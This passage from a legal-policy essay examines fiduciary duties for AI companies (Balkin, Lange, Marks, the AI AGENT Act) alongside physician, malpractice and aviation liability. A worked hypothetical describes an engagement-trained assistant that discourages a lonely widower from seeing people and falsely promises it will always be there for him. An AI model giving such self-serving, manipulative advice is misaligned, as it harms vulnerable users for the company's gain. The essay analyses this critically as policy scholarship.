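Erickson uses the physician as a standard example of a fiduciary, and Miller also counts doctors as fiduciaries, but courts have been less certain. The best-known American case is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and surgeons at the university's hospital in Los Angeles removed his spleen in 1976. He alleged that his physician, David Golde, knew before the operation that Moore's cells might be commercially valuable, and that for years Golde had him travel from Seattle to give blood and other samples without telling him why. The university patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells, and Golde received shares in a company that was developing it.

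California's Supreme Court held that Moore could not sue as the owner of the cells, but could sue because Golde had not disclosed his research and financial interests before obtaining consent. The court said this claim could be called either breach of fiduciary duty or lack of informed consent. It added in a footnote that "fiduciary" was in some respects too broad a word, since a physician has to disclose what is material to the patient's decision but is not the patient's financial adviser. The court did not hold that Golde had to give up his shares, whereas the trustee in *Keech* had to give up the lease.

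Other courts have disagreed about what the fiduciary label adds to a doctor's duties. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on the doctor's fiduciary duty when it gave patients a right of access to their medical records. Australia's High Court rejected the same claim in *Breen v Williams* (1996), partly because it thought fiduciary duties forbid disloyalty but do not require anyone to provide a benefit. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), the family of a patient who had died of a heart attack alleged that the doctor had not disclosed to the patient that his contract rewarded him for ordering fewer outside tests. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected the separate fiduciary claim because it duplicated the malpractice claim.

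Part of the difficulty is how doctors are paid. A surgeon paid by the operation gains by recommending surgery, and a doctor whose health plan rewards low spending gains by withholding tests. A strict no-conflict rule would make both arrangements unlawful without the patient's informed consent. American law tolerates them and bans narrower practices by statute. The Stark Law, for example, bars physicians from referring Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they have a financial interest, with a long list of exceptions. Patients also keep more control than the beneficiaries of a trust, because they can refuse each procedure. They have less control when they are unconscious or have only the doctor's advice to go on.

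### When advisers disclose their conflicts

The duty of investment advisers after *Capital Gains* and the physician's duty in *Moore* both depend heavily on disclosure. Disclosure is supposed to let the client or patient discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for more accurate estimates. Others examined the jars up close and advised the estimators.

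The researchers paid some advisers for how accurate the estimates were and others for how high they were. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who did not know.

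Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. For the saver with $100,000, written disclosure of the 7% commission could make the adviser push harder without making the saver much more sceptical.

The students guessing at coins had no licence or repeat customers, as a financial adviser does, and nobody in the experiment owed anyone a legal duty. Later work suggests that the effect also depends on whether advisers can refuse the conflicting incentive. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could refuse it, having to disclose it led many of them to do so. An independent adviser could do this by charging a flat fee instead of taking commissions, but an employee whose firm pays only by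 commission could not.

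## Fiduciary duty applied to AI companies

Legal scholars first proposed making technology companies fiduciaries because the companies held people's personal data. In a post on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove credits the idea to Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some online services already had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship with their users. Solove made a similar argument in 2004. The idea became a prominent policy proposal after Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, published *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* in 2016. Several scholars have since applied it to AI assistants, which store people's data, advise them and increasingly spend their money.

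### The dispute over information fiduciaries

Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. Users reveal a great deal to a search engine or social network, know little about what it does with the information, and cannot check. He argued that the company therefore owes them special duties, though lighter ones than a doctor's. It could still sell advertising, but could not use what it knew against the users who trusted it. For example, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain wrote that a map service should not send a driver on a detour past a pancake restaurant in exchange for payment from the restaurant.

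Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American technology companies are Delaware corporations, whose directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Facebook earned its money by keeping people on the site and selling advertisers access to them, so loyalty to users would conflict with its basic business, whereas a doctor's interest in fees only sometimes conflicts with a patient's health. A duty weak enough to leave that business unchanged would do little for users. Khan and Pozen also feared that legislators would adopt the fiduciary label and then neglect antitrust enforcement and direct limits on data collection.

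Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only by lawful means, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. He also meant the duty to work alongside antitrust and privacy law. He seems right on the narrow legal point, but the practical worry remains, because a company that earns most of its revenue from conduct the duty forbids has a strong reason to interpret the duty narrowly. Some supporters now accept that the duty must be combined with other measures. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* calls fiduciary standards for AI agents necessary but probably insufficient without measures such as antitrust enforcement.

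In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks gives a different explanation for why the original proposal never took hold in law. Social networks don't serve a defined purpose on the user's behalf, and users don't delegate much to them or depend on them as they would on an adviser. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages that delegation and dependence.

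### Product design as an undertaking

Nobody appoints an AI developer as a trustee, so Lange relies on courts' practice of finding fiduciary relationships from the facts of a relationship. The developer must have discretion over the user's interests and have undertaken to act in them, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Discretion alone is not enough, since employers have it over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries.

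No developer signs such an undertaking, and many disclaim one. Lange finds an implied undertaking in the product's design. A company that builds an assistant to express attentiveness, constancy and concern for the user invites the user to rely on it, and fiduciary law can hold people to an implied undertaking even when their contract denies it. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, and is designed for long use. Once the facts cross the threshold, the developer owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour (telling users what they need to know to protect themselves). A stronger undertaking makes each duty more demanding. Lange thinks even an ordinary general-purpose assistant crosses the threshold after months of use with custom instructions and personal context.

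I expect a court would resist this step. Hotels also train receptionists to be attentive, but that doesn't make guests beneficiaries of a fiduciary duty. Lange can answer that guests disclose little to receptionists and rely on them for little, but then fiduciary status depends on how much disclosure and reliance are enough. Stockbrokers cultivated their customers' trust for decades and still often persuaded courts that they were salespeople, not fiduciaries.

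Marks offers a more detailed test, in which a court would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. A chatbot that tells a distressed user it is acting as their therapist could therefore create a duty even if the company never advertised therapy. The case for a duty is weaker if the user merely imagines that a general chatbot has such authority. If a duty exists, the deployer would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on, without becoming the user's doctor or lawyer.

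Marks would also stop companies from disclaiming these duties in standard terms of service. Easterbrook and Fischel's contract theory would permit more disclaimers, but if a disclaimer were enough to remove the duties, nearly every company would use one.

The two accounts also differ over who owes the duties. If a bank's savings assistant flatters customers into risky investments because of how the developer trained it, Marks would hold the bank responsible. Lange would also hold the developer responsible for the training it controlled. Marks's version gives the customer a clear defendant, but the bank may be unable to correct the fault.

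### What agency law can and cannot supply

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and employees. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the relationship arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Kolt finds the same problems in AI agents that economists and courts have long found in human ones. The agent has information the user lacks and discretion over how to pursue a vague goal, and it may serve someone else's interests or pass work to others.

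The usual remedies of pay, supervision and sanctions work less well for AI agents, partly because a bonus doesn't motivate software in the ordinary sense and software has no assets to seize. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make agents' activity visible and establish who is liable for it.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford, notes that the law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so software cannot be a legal agent. Courts are also unlikely to treat the company as the user's agent, because a principal must control the agent's actions and users do not control what OpenAI or Amazon does. The brief concludes that agency law can serve as a template for a duty of loyalty, but that Congress or a regulator has to impose the duty.

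Marks thinks courts can begin imposing fiduciary duties without legislation. Marks relies on fiduciary relationships that courts find in the facts of a case, and these do not require the beneficiary to control the fiduciary, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But courts deciding case by case can reach opposite results, as Canadian and Australian courts did over patients' access to their medical records.

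Even a statute imposing a duty of loyalty would have to specify who owes it. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts human agency, in which one agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, with AI agents whose behaviour depends on trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, worry that these parties will blame one another and all escape liability. They would base responsibility on fault, the ability to prevent harm, or benefit from the technology, so several parties could be responsible at once. One suggestion is to presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care.

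Custers and colleagues also suggest partial duties, under which a company that hosts a model might have to report a fault to the developer but not fix it. They concede that their approach could discourage innovation and may not close every gap. The duty they call fiduciary is also looser than a trustee's, since it largely means taking other parties' vulnerabilities into account. It could make several companies more careful, but would not necessarily make any of them give up a profit.

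### An assistant that advises a lonely user

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose assistant partly on how long users keep talking, and a widower talks to it for two hours every evening. His sister has invited him to a weekly dinner with her friends. He is nervous and asks the assistant whether to go. It tells him not to force himself and says it will always be there for him.

A simplified formula shows the conflict. Suppose training scores each reply as *b* + *λm*, where *b* is the reply's benefit to the user, *m* is how many more minutes he is likely to talk, and *λ* is the weight the company puts on those minutes. Encouraging him to go has a benefit of 8 and leads to 5 more minutes. Telling him to stay in has a benefit of 3 and leads to 45. The bad advice scores higher once *λ* exceeds 0.125. For example, the good advice leads by 8.5 to 7.5 when *λ* is 0.1, but trails by 9 to 12 when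 *λ* is 0.2.

**Loyalty.** On Lange's account, the company is in breach at either weight, because its own interest in his time partly determines the advice. As in *Boardman*, a good result is no defence. The company must eliminate the conflict if it can, here by setting *λ* to zero. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training, having outsiders review the training, and recording the reasons for decisions. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity.

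The conflict of interest is harder to neutralise in AI than in finance. A financial adviser can in principle set the commission aside and think about the client, whereas a model trained on engagement has the company's interest built into how it answers. Even with *λ* set to zero, some problems would remain, because no company can measure *b* directly. Companies use substitutes such as users' ratings, and people tend to rate flattery highly. Lange treats a poor substitute as a failure of care at first, but as disloyalty if the company knows about the fault and leaves it in place because fixing it would reduce engagement.

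**Care.** By comparing many thousands of users over months, the company could notice that the widower has gradually stopped seeing people, which he may not notice himself. Lange thinks the company must look for such harm, and that failing to look is a breach even if it could not have prevented the harm. It would also need a written plan for responding, and independent reviewers with access to its monitoring and cost figures. A company may limit monitoring to protect privacy, but may not choose a design to avoid finding out about harm. Lange concedes that this monitoring gives the company more power over the people it is meant to protect.

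**Candour.** The company cannot truthfully promise that the assistant will always be there, because it may change or withdraw the product next month. It would have to train the assistant not to make such promises, and give users notice and reasons before important changes. Warning users at sign-up that the assistant tends to agree with people would not be enough, since they forget warnings or assume the current conversation is an exception. Lange cites a study of the companion app Replika by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose about fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved. Posts are an imperfect measure of users' health, but they suggest that the change mattered a lot to some people.

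**Good faith.** Suppose the company now decides that lonely people should talk to the assistant less, so it makes the assistant curt. It announces the change and loses money as a result. Lange would still find a breach if the change rested only on the company's view of how its users should live, because they never gave it authority over that. This is in tension with the duty of care, which may require the company to act once monitoring shows that long conversations are isolating people. Lange would require a stronger justification, outside review and, where possible, a choice for users. An evening time limit that the widower could switch off would probably satisfy both duties, but it might not help him much.

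### Bills in Congress

The closest federal proposal to a duty of loyalty is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a Senate discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July and that it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would let people send AI agents of their choice to shop, manage accounts or post for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Providers of those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator.

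Under the June text, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and use the user's data only for the task. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says the bill imposes "a duty of loyalty to their user".

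The draft's duties are stricter than the ordinary law of trusts in that no contract or user consent can waive them, but they are weaker on profits that don't harm the user. Suppose a travel agent program books the best hotel for the user, and its provider collects a commission from the hotel. The user has suffered no detriment. The no-profit rule in *Boardman* would make a human fiduciary hand over that commission unless the client had consented, but nothing in the draft's duties clearly requires the provider to do so.

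The bill's wording is also a problem because it forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that a duty placed on software would be unenforceable. The Senate draft partly deals with this by requiring providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant, and by attributing a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. The draft is less clear about what a provider would owe after one disloyal purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

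The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. This matters because disloyal agents may cost each person very little. If an agent overcharged ten million people by $5 each, the provider would gain $50 million and hardly anyone would notice or sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough.

Their own proposal puts the duty directly on developers and deployers. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, avoid steering users toward their own products against users' interests, get informed consent before using data for anything beyond the task, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with delegated authority, starting in fields such as finance and health. Their model is ERISA, which makes people fiduciaries only to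 the extent that they perform certain functions. The risk of this approach is that some advice isn't covered, as is usually the case with one-time rollover advice under ERISA.

The widower would gain little from Warner's bill unless his assistant acted for him on a large platform. Representative Valerie Foushee's *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, addresses his situation more directly but creates no general duty of loyalty. Chatbot providers could not use his conversations to target advertising, and they would have to assess their products monthly for the risk of emotional dependence and publish information about the results. They would also have to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of dependence, but only for users under 18. The bill would forbid providers to imply that a chatbot's output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's, whereas Marks would let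 that claim help establish a duty.

In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft that would instead place a duty of care on AI developers (Roll Call, 2026). A duty of care alone would not necessarily stop a competent developer from taking commissions at users' expense.

### Directors' duties to shareholders

Khan and Pozen's objection also applies to AI companies. The controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, openly put its users and community ahead of profit, and they adopted a takeover defence to protect that culture after their deaths. eBay, a minority shareholder, challenged the defence. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck it down and held that directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. A board that voluntarily gave up engagement revenue could usually defend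 the decision as good for the company's long-term reputation, but the board would be safer if the law required it to give up that revenue.

If a statute required AI companies to be loyal to users, Delaware directors could not knowingly have the company break it for profit. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders in health care and finance, and sometimes override them. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) describes how harm to third parties can lead to claims against the company and then against its directors and officers, including claims by shareholders on the company's behalf. Petrin finds little specific judicial guidance on directors' duties concerning AI, but expects cases about harm to outsiders to help define them. A duty to users could therefore give directors a reason, under their existing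 duties, to watch for disloyal products.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives a board more freedom to favour users, but users have no fiduciary claim because, under the statute, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty.

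### Conflicts between users and harm to outsiders

A trustee may have a handful of beneficiaries, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of users who want different things. A warmer assistant might comfort one lonely person and make another more isolated. The trustee's duty of impartiality could stop a company from favouring the users who bring in the most revenue, but the company would still have to decide how warm the assistant should be.

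The conflict is sharper when two users bargain against each other through agents from the same company. A lawyer would normally refuse to represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, but an AI company could hardly turn away every customer whose opponent also uses its product. Marks would answer that the duty arises from a specific deployment, and that the corporation does not owe it to all its users at large. The company could then keep each side's information separate and have each agent bargain for its own user. Law firms build similar barriers between teams, but the arrangement would work only if the company did not design the agents to favour whichever outcome paid it more.

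People who are not users have no claim to loyalty. If the widower asked his assistant to pester his sister's friends with messages, a perfectly loyal assistant might do it. Fiduciary law does not excuse crimes or other wrongs that an agent commits for a principal, but outsiders have to rely on other law for protection. Loyalty to users is a poor tool for protecting everyone else, and extending it to the public would weaken the promise to put the user first. Outsiders can also be responsible for a breach. Solove describes *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which an insurance company faced liability for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidences. By analogy, an advertiser that paid for disloyal recommendations might be liable along with the company that made them.

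### Models that nobody hosts

Lange's argument depends on a developer that hosts the system and keeps control of it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify a copy. Lange leaves open whether the original developer, the local operator or nobody owes a duty when users run models themselves.

A company that runs a companion app on an open-weight model still controls what its users experience. It sets the persona and memory and can replace the model, so it can owe the duties as deployer. The case is harder when the widower runs the model on his own computer. Nobody can secretly alter his copy or read his conversations through it, which removes much of the power that justifies a fiduciary duty. But training may already have made the model flattering, and he may not be able to detect or correct that. A partial duty of the kind Custers and colleagues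 propose would fit the developer better, since the developer could publish a warning about a fault but could not recall every copy.

Warner's draft counts a user who operates an agent on their own behalf as the provider, so the widower might have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to ensure that his agent was loyal to him. Publishing the model would not by itself subject the developer to these duties.

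### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment limits what American legislatures can require AI companies to say, and perhaps what they can stop assistants from saying. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records and their use in marketing. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. Companies could cite both cases to challenge rules on data and advice.

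Balkin's 2016 article, partly in answer to this problem, argued that the Constitution permits somewhat more regulation of information fiduciaries because of their special power over the people who trust them. The law has long been able to punish a lawyer for exploiting a client's secret, even though revealing a secret involves speech. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act does not cover genuine newsletters that give everyone the same advice. Justice White, concurring, distinguished such publishing from the work of a professional who takes charge of a particular client's affairs. An assistant that remembers the widower's circumstances and advises him personally looks more like White's professional than a newsletter.

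The analogy does not settle how much regulation the Constitution allows, and courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Early in a 2025 case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. Advocates expect more legal challenges. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote *People-First Chatbot Bill* as model legislation for governments to adapt. They say they drafted it to withstand constitutional challenges after industry groups sued over other technology laws.

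Some loyalty rules would be easier to defend than others. A ban on taking payments from hotels that an agent recommends would be easier, because it regulates a transaction and leaves the company free to build an agent that praises any hotel. A limit on training models to maximise time in conversation is less certain, because a company could argue that the limit shapes what the model says. A rule requiring the assistant to tell the widower to go to dinner would be the hardest to defend.

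## Liability in medicine, aviation and environmental protection

A family living beside a chemical dump has entrusted nothing to the company that filled it, so the family has to rely mainly on tort law rather than fiduciary duty. Economists have studied hospitals, aircraft and polluting firms to see whether the threat of damages makes people more careful, and the results are mixed.

### When care is due

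The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a barge that sank in New York harbour. In January 1944, a tug crew working on the mooring lines let a group of barges drift loose. One struck a tanker, took on water and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's owner blamed the tug company, but the owner's bargee had been ashore since the previous day. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out.

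Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board the barge. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) times the loss the accident would cause (*L*). Hand thought a bargee should have been aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

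Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *B* should be compared with the fall in expected loss. Suppose a filling station has an old underground fuel tank with a 10% chance of leaking each year, and a leak does $150,000 of damage. A new tank would cost $10,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. It would prevent $12,000 of expected damage a year (8% of $150,000), so an owner who keeps the old tank is negligent.

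Strict liability also gives the owner a reason to buy the new tank, because the old one costs $15,000 a year in expected damages, while the new one costs $10,000 plus $3,000 for the leaks it doesn't prevent. Under negligence, an owner with the new tank pays only the $10,000, and the neighbours bear the $3,000.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why it matters who bears that remainder. If the station earns $12,000 a year before tank costs, it makes $2,000 under negligence and stays open, even though its leaks do $3,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability it loses $1,000 and closes. Strict liability therefore affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Courts also don't need to estimate *B* and *P*, which the owner usually knows better. However, victims who expect full compensation may take less care themselves, and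 courts often reduce damages for careless victims.

Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposed placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, whether or not that party did anything wrong. For the leaking tank, this is the station owner, since the neighbours can do little except test their water or move away. The cheapest cost avoider is harder to identify when a light aircraft crashes, because the manufacturer designs the fuel system but the pilot decides whether to take off in bad weather.

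### Choosing between liability and regulation

A government could also order every station to install a new tank. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and this kind of regulation.

Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who knows more. If a tank's owner knows more than the government about the tank, the soil and the cost of repairs, liability works better because it leaves the decision to the owner. Regulation works better when the government knows more, as it may about the long-term effects of a chemical.

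How well liability works also depends on whether the owner could pay for the harm. An owner who would go bankrupt after a serious leak has less to lose from it than the neighbours do.

The owner may also escape a lawsuit. Petrol can seep into a well for years before anyone notices, and it may have come from any of several stations. If only half of all leaks lead to a successful claim, the new tank saves the owner $6,000 a year in expected damages, which is less than the tank costs.

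The last consideration is administrative cost. Courts and lawyers get involved only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit safe stations as well as dangerous ones. But each lawsuit costs far more than an inspection.

Shavell concludes that legislatures and courts have chosen fairly sensibly between liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he argues that using both is generally best. A regulator who can't tell a risky site from a safe one has to set a standard that suits the average. Liability gives owners of unusually risky sites a reason to exceed that standard, and the standard sets a minimum for owners who expect to escape paying damages.

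### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is worth buying. But if the company that owns the plant has only $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected loss by only $5 million (0.5% of $1 billion), so the company doesn't buy it.

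Under strict liability, the company would buy the precaution only if it had more than $4 billion. A negligence rule works somewhat better, because a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Taking the precaution therefore removes the company's entire 1% chance of losing everything. This assumes that courts always recognise proper care.

| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it spend the $20 million? |
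|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

Higher damages don't help, because a company with $1 billion loses the same amount whether the court awards $10 billion or $100 billion. A liability cap has a similar effect on companies that could pay more. If a statute limits damages to $1 billion, a company with $10 billion makes the same calculation as one with $1 billion.

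Governments can respond by making a parent company or lender liable too, by requiring insurance, or by ordering the precaution directly. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution. For an insurer that covers the full $10 billion, the precaution would reduce expected claims by $50 million, so the insurer could cut the premium by more than the precaution costs. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the company has no more reason to be careful than before.

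### Malpractice law

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things that a patient suing for malpractice has to prove: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor fell short of professional standards, this caused an injury, and the injury led to a loss that the court can compensate. Courts usually base the standard on what competent doctors do, and seldom calculate anything like *B* and *P* themselves.

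Almost all American doctors who risk malpractice suits carry insurance, and their premiums typically depend more on specialty and location than on how carefully they practise. In England, NHS hospitals pay for their employees' negligence through a state-run scheme. Doctors therefore seldom pay damages themselves, but they still lose time and may suffer stress and harm to their reputation. According to figures that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, 31% of American physicians have been sued for malpractice, though more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment.

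Malpractice premiums or payouts rose sharply in the mid-1970s, early 1980s and early 2000s, and many states responded by limiting lawsuits. The most important limits are caps on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. California set its cap at $250,000 in 1975 and didn't raise it for almost half a century. These caps don't reduce compensation for lost wages, so they most affect injured people who earned little, such as children and retired people.

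### How rarely negligence leads to a claim

Malpractice law can deter carelessness only if careless doctors face claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, tested this with the records of 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers judged from the records which patients had been injured by negligent treatment. The researchers then searched a statewide database for the patients' malpractice claims.

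They found 280 patients with negligent injuries, of whom eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 3.2%. At that rate, negligence that does $500,000 of harm leads to an average of about $7,650 in damages, even if every claim succeeds in full. Insurance then spreads most of that cost over other doctors.

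The state had about 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, but far fewer than one in eight of those injuries led to a claim, because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. Some of those claims may have been justified, since a hospital record can leave out a mistake. But a doctor who sees colleagues sued after apparently careful treatment, while careless treatment goes unnoticed, learns little about how to avoid a lawsuit.

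### Whether malpractice law improves care

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients do better where doctors face a greater risk of liability. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. Of the 16 studies of obstetric care, nine found no association and seven found limited evidence of one.

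*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, warns that the review may have been biased toward finding no effect. The review combined studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of premiums and claims. The editorial adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their liability risk. If so, comparing states with slightly different rules would show little effect even if doctors were generally afraid of lawsuits.

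Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a setting with a much larger difference in liability. American service members could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families could sue in both places. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes their study, which used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared service members treated on and off base, then made the same comparison among people who could always sue, to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also followed patients who had to switch to civilian hospitals when military ones closed.

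Frakes and Gruber found that hospital spending was about 5% lower for military patients who could not sue, and that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. They found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, though they did not regard this as conclusive. The results may not apply to civilian care, because military doctors usually earn a salary and so gain less from ordering tests than many civilian doctors do, and because service members are healthier than most patients.

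Doctors therefore seem to respond to liability, contrary to one reading of the review by Mello and colleagues. They order more tests, perhaps because a test result is useful in court even if the patient didn't need the test. Some of the extra tests probably help patients, but the study found no sign that they reduced deaths or readmissions.

Other evidence suggests that liability can prevent some injuries. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable hospital injuries became more common after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped non-economic damages in the early 2000s. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no similar decline in care after damage caps, but found signs of better treatment where states had raised the standard of care required of doctors. Courtemanche and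 Garuccio report that this improvement occurred in areas where care had been poor.

The finding about standards is encouraging because doctors can learn what to change from a clearer or stricter standard, while a larger award mostly teaches them that lawsuits are expensive. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages reduce medical spending and generally don't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their review. They acknowledge that a study may find no effect because it is too imprecise to detect one, and that a full judgment on caps would have to count what malpractice victims lose.

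### Airline liability from Warsaw to Montreal

Airline passengers can do even less than patients to prevent an accident, and they often die in the same crash that destroys the evidence. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 therefore presumed that the airline was at fault in accidents on international flights. It had to compensate injured passengers unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. In return, the convention capped compensation at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, which American lawyers usually converted to about $8,300. Governments wanted the cap to protect a young industry that a single crash could bankrupt.

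A 1955 protocol doubled the cap, but the United States still thought it was too low and gave notice in 1965 that it would leave the convention. It stayed after airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 on flights to, from or through the country, even if they had taken all necessary measures.

Families could recover more than the cap only by proving wilful misconduct. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, relatives had to show that the airline's failures in baggage security amounted to wilful misconduct, and a New York jury agreed in 1992 that they did. The low cap gave families a reason to fight a long case about the airline's state of mind, which the presumption of fault was meant to make unnecessary.

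The Montreal Convention of 1999, in force since 2003, removed the overall cap. An airline is strictly liable for a passenger's proven loss up to a threshold, originally 100,000 special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies. The threshold has been 151,880, or a little over $200,000, since December 2024. The airline must also pay any loss above it unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible. The airline, which has the maintenance records and employs the crew, therefore has to prove that it was careful, and most families don't have to reconstruct what happened in the cockpit.

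The convention also requires governments to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. EU legislation in 2004 set a minimum of 250,000 special drawing rights per passenger and required separate cover for people on the ground.

It is unclear how much these liability rules improved safety. Flying became much safer under the low Warsaw limits and kept getting safer under Montreal, but regulation, technology and accident investigation were also improving. An airline that crashes also loses customers, regardless of what it owes the victims.

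### Small aircraft after 1994

A change in American law let economists test more cleanly how liability affects the safety of small private aircraft. Manufacturers such as Cessna, Beech and Piper could face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in new aircraft sales to this increase, and estimate that the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. High interest rates also hurt sales in those years, so liability may not explain the whole fall.

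The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses this cut-off to separate the behaviour of pilots from that of manufacturers. A company can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a change in accidents just after the cut-off is probably due to owners and pilots behaving differently.

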